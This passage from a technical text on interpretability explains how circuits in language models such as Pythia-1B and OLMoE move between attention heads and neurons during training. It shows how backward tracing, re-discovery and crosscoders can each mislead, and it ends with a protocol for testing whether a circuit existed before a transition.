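Researchers must first choose which components to ablate or transplant. They usually choose them at the end of training, when the ability is strongest and the circuit is easiest to find, and then test the same components at earlier checkpoints, which is called backward tracing. This is how Dahiya and Blondin chose their suppressing head and how Nanda and colleagues chose their key frequencies.

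The method works well if the same components perform the function throughout training. If different components performed it earlier, ablating the final ones at an early checkpoint has little effect, and the network seems to lack a circuit for the function even though it had a working one. Such turnover is common enough in language models to make this a serious risk.

### The same algorithm in different heads

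In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) ran a new search for circuits at each public checkpoint of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Their four tasks included the Mary-and-John task, subject-verb agreement, and completing "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. They used gradients to estimate the importance of every connection, then kept the smallest set that reached at least 80 per cent of the model's performance.

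In Pythia-160M, some heads lost a function while others took it over. A head in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Successor heads raise the score of the next item in a sequence, such as Friday after Thursday. The main successor head lost this behaviour towards the end of training, just as a head in layer 11 became better at it. Performance on the tasks stayed fairly stable.

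To find out whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads, Tigges and colleagues worked out how the finished Pythia-160M does the Mary-and-John task. Its circuit resembles the one in GPT-2 small, except that it also relies on heads that lower the score for "John". They then tested each step of the circuit at successive checkpoints, using whichever heads behaved in the right way at the time:

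importance of a step = effect of ablating its heads / effect of ablating everything that could have supplied the same input

The scores were generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the heads that act directly on the names. They did not shift sharply when individual heads joined or left the circuit, so the algorithm can evidently stay the same while the heads that carry it out change. The larger models gave similar results.

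However, the tests covered only one of the four tasks and started only after every type of head had appeared in the circuit, so they don't show how the models handled the sentences before the transition. They were also based on the finished model's algorithm, so a different algorithm earlier in training could have shown up only as a low score.

### Subject-verb agreement after the jump

Yao and colleagues followed agreement through training in Pythia-1B and in ten runs of Pythia-410M with different random seeds. Every model was below 2 per cent accuracy at step 512, but by step 2,000 the ten smaller models had reached a median of 96.9 per cent and Pythia-1B had reached 99.0 per cent. By the end of training, accuracy was slightly lower, at 91.7 and 94.8 per cent respectively. Judged by accuracy alone, the models had finished learning agreement within the first 2 per cent of training.

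The heads kept changing, though. At each checkpoint, Yao and colleagues measured how much each head contributed at the position just before the verb, and ranked the heads by the lower of their necessity and sufficiency scores. The table tracks the three main heads in Pythia-1B across checkpoints. L15H7 is head 7 in layer 15, counting both from zero.

| Step | L15H7 | L15H2 | L13H7 |
|---|---|---|---|
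| 1,000 | 42.5% | 48.4% | 1.7% or less |
| 2,000 | 49.4% | 30.7% | 3.5% or less |
| 5,000 | 51.2% | 24.2% | 11.5% |
| 8,000 | 42.8% | 18.0% | 21.6% |
| 18,000 | 24.5% | 15.1% | 41.1% |
| 50,000 | 8.5% | 13.9% | 54.9% |
| 143,000 | 3.9% | 14.2% | 67.1% |

Two heads in layer 15 account for most of the circuit's effect early in training, and a head in layer 13 accounts for most of it by the end. The change is gradual and happens long after accuracy has levelled off.

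### A false verdict at step 2,000

Suppose an analyst studies the finished model and finds L13H7. Mean-ablating this head reduces the agreement gap from 3.48 to 1.15, a necessity of 67 per cent, so the head looks central to the circuit. When the analyst repeats the test at step 2,000, where the gap is 3.21, the head scores at most 3.5 per cent. If that score measures necessity, ablation lowers the gap by at most 0.11. Swapping in only what the head carries from the subject also has little effect, scoring 0.017 compared with 0.497 for L15H7.

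At step 2,000, L15H7 and L15H2 were already carrying the subject's number (singular or plural) to the place where the model predicts the verb, a job that L13H7 later took over. The analyst's measurements are all correct, but the analyst wrongly concludes that the agreement circuit did not exist at step 2,000 and formed later, perhaps by step 18,000. Because the model was already 99 per cent accurate, the analyst might add that it must have relied on a cruder rule at first and then replaced it with a proper circuit, as in grokking.

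Choosing checkpoints closer to the jump in accuracy would not help. L13H7 carries almost nothing from the subject at steps 256, 1,000 or 2,000, so the ability would seem to have appeared without any change in the circuit.

At step 2,000, the high accuracy should at least make the analyst suspect a missed circuit, because some mechanism must be performing the task. Before a transition, the analyst has no such warning, since a model that fails the task may have no circuit or may have a weak or masked one in heads that the analyst has not tested.

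Backward tracing fails less badly in some runs. In four of the ten Pythia-410M runs, the leading head was the same at step 2,000 and at the end of training. In the run with seed 1, for example, the leading head scored 90 per cent at step 2,000 and 81 per cent at the end, so tracing it backwards would have given roughly the right answer. In the run with seed 8, by contrast, a head in layer 22 scored 85 per cent at step 2,000, but the leading head at the end was in layer 16. None of the models, including Pythia-1B, had the same top three heads at both checkpoints. Yao and colleagues found no pattern that would predict in which runs the leading head changes, so a result from one run does not reliably predict the result in another.

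### Neurons that outlast a head

The conclusion can also depend on which part of the circuit the analyst traces. Yao and colleagues looked for the smallest group of feed-forward neurons at the subject's position that was at least 50 per cent necessary and 50 per cent sufficient. In Pythia-1B, this group shrank from about 555 neurons at step 2,000 to 42 at step 8,000 and 21 at step 18,000. All 21 were among the earlier 42, and 18 of them were still in the final group of 31.

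These neurons stayed in the circuit, but the main head they acted through changed. To identify that head, Yao and colleagues altered a neuron's activation and measured the effect on the verb, then repeated the test while holding fixed what one head carried from the neuron's position. Any effect that disappeared must have passed through that head. The important neurons mostly acted through L15H7 early in training and through L13H7 by the end. At step 8,000, much of the circuit was already in use but L13H7 was a minor component, so what an analyst finds at that step depends on whether they trace the neurons or L13H7.

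Tracing the neurons back to step 2,000 would work less well, because the function was spread over so many of them at that point. Adding the 16 highest-ranking neurons to the heads at that checkpoint produced only 12 per cent of the gain in necessity that came from adding 1,024, compared with 52 per cent at the end of training. A few neurons from the final circuit could therefore look unimportant early on even if they were already contributing.

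Training can also replace every neuron in the group. The Pythia-410M run with seed 3 had a sudden rise in loss at around step 83,000. Its group contained 12 neurons at step 50,000 and 30 at the end, with none in common, although its accuracy on agreement did not fall. This is an extreme case, since most runs kept their neurons, but measuring only agreement would not have revealed the training instability that caused it.

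### Induction heads that fade

The set of heads that act as induction heads also changes during training. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, tracked induction heads in Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and OLMoE, which each have about a billion active parameters. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its feed-forward networks for each token. Xu tested every head at up to ten checkpoints per model, using sequences of random tokens in which one pair occurred and its first token then appeared again. A head counted as an induction head if its attention to the correct position was at least 50 times its average attention elsewhere.

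Xu compared the heads that passed this test when induction first appeared with those that passed at the end, using Jaccard overlap:

Jaccard overlap = number of heads in both sets / number of heads in at least one set

An overlap of 1 means the sets are identical, and 0 means they share no heads. The overlap was 0.33 for both Pythia and OLMo, and 0.29 for OLMoE. All three values stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 when Xu varied the threshold from 30 to 100 times the average, so the low overlap does not depend on the exact threshold.

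However, different histories can produce the same overlap. If head A forms first and B and C join it later, the overlap is 1/3. It is also 1/3 if the early heads are A and B and the final ones are A and C. No head drops out in the first case, so testing the final set at the early checkpoint would still include A. In the second case, the same test would miss B, which might have produced half of the early circuit's effect. OLMo's low overlap came entirely from heads joining, whereas Pythia and OLMoE also lost strong early heads. One of OLMoE's fell from 165 times the average to 3 times.

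A head that no longer attends in the expected way may still be useful, so Xu also zero-ablated the fading heads. The table gives the change in accuracy on the random sequences, in percentage points.

| Heads ablated | When induction first appeared | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: heads that faded | −10.2 | +0.3 |
| Pythia: final circuit | not given | −3.8 |
| OLMoE: heads that faded | −10.3 | −4.0 |
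| OLMoE: L6H1, which faded | not given | −3.1 |
| OLMoE: L10H2, which faded | not given | −0.3 |
| OLMoE: L3H15, never an induction head | not given | −3.2 |

Whether the fading heads still mattered depended on what they turned into. The three in Pythia became attention sinks, which put most of their attention on the first token whatever the text contains. At the end of training, ablating them had no more effect than ablating random heads from the same layers. L10H2 in OLMoE also became a sink and stopped mattering, but L6H1 became a duplicate-token head and still mattered.

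Xu argues that finding a token's previous occurrence is one step of induction, so L6H1 changed roles within the same circuit. The basic two-head mechanism has no separate step of this kind, which makes the result for L3H15 important. That head detected duplicates throughout training and never showed the induction pattern, yet ablating it caused a 3.2-point drop, compared with about 0.5 for random heads. A search based on the induction pattern alone would have missed it.

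The two columns are hard to compare directly because the finished models got only 4 to 5 per cent of the sequences right, so no ablation could have lowered their accuracy by 10 points. Their low accuracy doesn't explain the result for Pythia's fading heads, though, because ablating the final circuit still lowered accuracy by 3.8 points. Xu had only one training run of each model, and only OLMoE had heads that faded into duplicate detection. The distinction between the two outcomes is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from only a handful of heads.

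### Heads that change function

Backward tracing can also lead to the opposite mistake, when a component matters early for a different reason. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads. The output of a function-vector head represents the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate, such as giving a word's opposite. To score each head, they ran prompts whose example answers had been shuffled, replaced the head's output with its average over correct prompts for the same task, and measured how much more likely the right answer became.

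In seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that ended with high function-vector scores started with induction scores as high as those of dedicated induction heads. As training continued, their induction scores fell and their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed in the other direction.

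They suggest that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism. They also consider that these heads may perform both functions, and that their induction scores fall because their attention has become more varied. Against this second reading, they note that ablating function-vector heads with low induction scores still does serious damage. But they ran those ablations on finished models, so the results cannot show what the heads were doing earlier in training. Ablating the same heads at each checkpoint, on both repeated sequences and tasks with examples, would test the two readings better.

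This complicates tracing function-vector heads back through training. The models began to improve at learning from examples around when induction heads appeared. Ablating the eventual function-vector heads at step 2,000 might lower accuracy because some of them were working as induction heads at that point. An experimenter could easily mistake the drop for evidence that the function-vector mechanism already existed.

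Ablation at a single checkpoint can also mislead when heads serve more than one function. In the finished models, ablating the strongest induction heads reduced accuracy on tasks with examples more than ablating random heads did. Yin and Steinhardt then repeated the experiment without ablating any head in the top 2 per cent for function vectors. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads now reduced accuracy about as much as ablating random heads. Most of the apparent effect of induction had come from heads that scored highly for both functions.

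A head's effect can change sign during training. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, tested Pythia-1B on nested brackets, where the model has to predict the correct closing bracket. They zero-ablated three heads in layer 7 and measured the change in the margin between the correct bracket's logit and a wrong one's. At step 1,000, only L7H4 helped, and ablating it reduced the margin by 0.28. By step 3,000, L7H5 and L7H2 were helping and L7H4 was hurting. At step 32,000, ablating L7H4 increased the margin by 0.24 and ablating L7H5 increased it by 0.08, while L7H2 still helped.

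An experimenter who tested only step 32,000 might think L7H4 was a competitor that had been masking the circuit, although it was the first of the three to contribute. L7H4 helped again at step 5,000 before becoming harmful a second time, so two checkpoints would not be enough to show how its effect changed during training.

In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tracked all 1,024 attention heads of OLMo-7B through training, testing the model on facts such as the capital of Canada. They sorted the heads by whether they contributed throughout the sentence, mainly to the names in it, to the answers for one type of question, or to the answer for a single fact. The number of active heads rose from 113 at step 5,000 to 423 in the finished model. The set of heads specific to single answers changed most. Even in the last snapshot before the finished model, its Jaccard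 overlap with the final set was only 0.2.

That snapshot came from step 200,000 of about 652,000, less than a third of the way through training. Hakimi and colleagues also inferred the roles from how much each component contributed to the output, without ablating anything. A head gained or lost a role when its average participation crossed 0.1, so a small fluctuation could count as a switch. The results are good evidence that the pattern of contributions keeps changing, but not that the model's dependence on each head changes as much.

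### Five ways to follow a circuit

Researchers can avoid relying on the final components, but each alternative has its own typical error.

| Method | What the experimenter does | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Backward tracing | Finds the components at the end and tests them earlier | The circuit looks absent when other components were doing the job |
| Forward tracing | Finds the components early and tests them later | The circuit looks lost when other components have taken over |
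| Re-discovery | Searches again at every checkpoint | Chance findings look like turnover |
| Testing by role | Ablates whichever components show a chosen behaviour at each checkpoint | Components that contribute in another way go unnoticed |
| Crosscoders | Matches internal features across checkpoints | A shared feature looks like a shared mechanism |

Backward tracing requires only one search and suits the narrower question of when a particular component began to matter. Forward tracing from L15H7 and L15H2 at step 2,000 would reveal the early agreement circuit that tracing L13H7 backwards misses. By the end of training, though, L15H7's score is only 3.9 per cent, so forward tracing alone could suggest that the model had lost most of its agreement circuit. Tigges and colleagues warn that circuits from early checkpoints with poor performance are generally not meaningful, so forward tracing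 should begin just after the transition, when the model can do the task.

Re-discovery does not depend on the components staying the same, but it involves testing so many of them that some will look important by chance. Suppose that none of Pythia-1B's 128 heads matters at some checkpoint and that each measured effect has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 logits. The largest effect will typically be about 0.26 logits, and a different head will probably have the largest effect at the next checkpoint, which would look like turnover even though there was no circuit.

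Chance hits do occur in Xu's data. Xu repeated the induction test on Pythia-1B with a randomly chosen position in place of the correct one. At each of five checkpoints, 99 per cent of the scores were no higher than about 2 times the average, far below the threshold of 50. But the highest score exceeded 50 at four of the five checkpoints and reached 768 at one of them. The experimenter can estimate how much turnover comes from chance by searching twice at the same checkpoint with different prompts. If those searches overlap by only 0.4, an overlap of 0.33 between checkpoints is weak evidence of change.

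A search that ablates one head at a time can also miss a group of heads that substitute for one another. Ji and colleagues found such a group in the eight heads of Pythia-1B's first layer. At step 32,000, ablating all eight together lowered the bracket margin by 2.80, from about 3.55, while the drops from ablating each head separately added up to only 0.08. By the end of training, the joint drop was 1.56 and the separate drops added up to 1.33, although the intact model's margin was almost the same. Judged by single ablations alone, these heads would seem to join the circuit late, even though the group mattered more at step 32,000 than at the end of training.

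Testing heads by role lets researchers follow a function as it moves between heads, as Tigges and colleagues did with the Mary-and-John circuit. This requires a good description of the function. For example, the duplicate-token heads in OLMoE would fail a test for induction even though they are necessary for the task. Researchers usually base the description on the finished model, so they can also miss an early circuit that worked differently.

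### Matching features with crosscoders

Crosscoders follow the information in the network instead of the components that carry it. A crosscoder is a separate, small network that learns to describe the activations of two or more checkpoints with one shared list of features. For two checkpoints processing the same token, the description is

early activation ≈ f₁u₁ + f₂u₂ + f₃u₃ + ...

late activation ≈ f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + ...

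Here f₁ is the strength of feature 1 on that token, and u₁ and v₁ are the directions that represent it at the early and late checkpoints. Training keeps most strengths at zero on any one token, so that each feature has a fairly specific meaning. If the late network has a feature that the early one lacks, the feature's early direction should be close to zero.

Because each checkpoint has its own directions, this method can match information that the networks store differently. Such differences are a common obstacle to grafts and transplants. In principle, the method could also match the subject's grammatical number in Pythia-1B at steps 2,000 and 143,000, even though different heads carry it to the verb at each step.

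*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) applies the method to pairs and triplets of pretraining checkpoints. One feature responds to the letters "ans" in words such as "vans". Its relative effect on the output fell from 0.53 after 1 billion tokens of training to 0.33 after 4 billion and 0.15 after 286 billion. Comparing checkpoints can reveal functions that fade like this, which researchers would overlook if they searched only the finished model.

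Crosscoders reconstruct activations less accurately when the checkpoints they compare are further apart in training. Replacing the real activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction raised the loss by less than 0.2 in most cases, but by about 0.35 when the amounts of training differed widely. Those crosscoders also had more dead features, which never became active. The loss of Pythia-160M fell by 0.77 between steps 1,000 and 3,000, so a crosscoder that raises the loss by 0.35 could easily leave out information that a circuit needs.

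Even a good match doesn't show that the two checkpoints use a feature in the same way. Both may represent the fact that a noun is plural because both receive the same word as input, even if the earlier checkpoint can't yet use that fact to choose a verb. The experimenter still has to ablate the feature at each checkpoint and measure the effect on the answer.

### A test protocol

The following procedure combines these methods to test whether a circuit existed before a transition.

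1. **Select components on separate data.** Search for the circuit just after the transition and again at the end of training, then measure the effects of the chosen components on new prompts. Yao and colleagues used 400 sentence pairs to find components and 192 others to evaluate them. A head that came top by luck should lose most of its apparent effect on the new prompts.

2. **Trace in both directions.** Test the early and final components at every checkpoint, including several before the transition, and ablate them together as well as one at a time. If the early set matters just after the transition and the final set doesn't, the circuit has turned over. Only the early set is then a good candidate for explaining the transition. Include an unrelated task to check for general damage.

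3. **Compare with matched random components.** Draw several sets with the same number of components, of the same type and from the same layers, and ablate them in the same way. Xu used between four and eight random draws, which is enough to expose a large effect but gives only a rough idea of how much random sets vary. The 200 sets that Dahiya and Blondin used are much better for judging a small one.

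4. **Report raw effects.** Give the logit difference before and after each intervention, next to any percentage, since percentages are unreliable near a transition.

5. **Attempt a transplant.** Move the components from just after the transition into a checkpoint from before it, together with any partners they need. For agreement in Pythia-1B, this means moving L15H7 and L15H2 from step 2,000 into step 512. Moving L13H7 from the finished model might also produce correct verbs, but it would not explain the original jump, because that head had almost no role in agreement until thousands of steps later.
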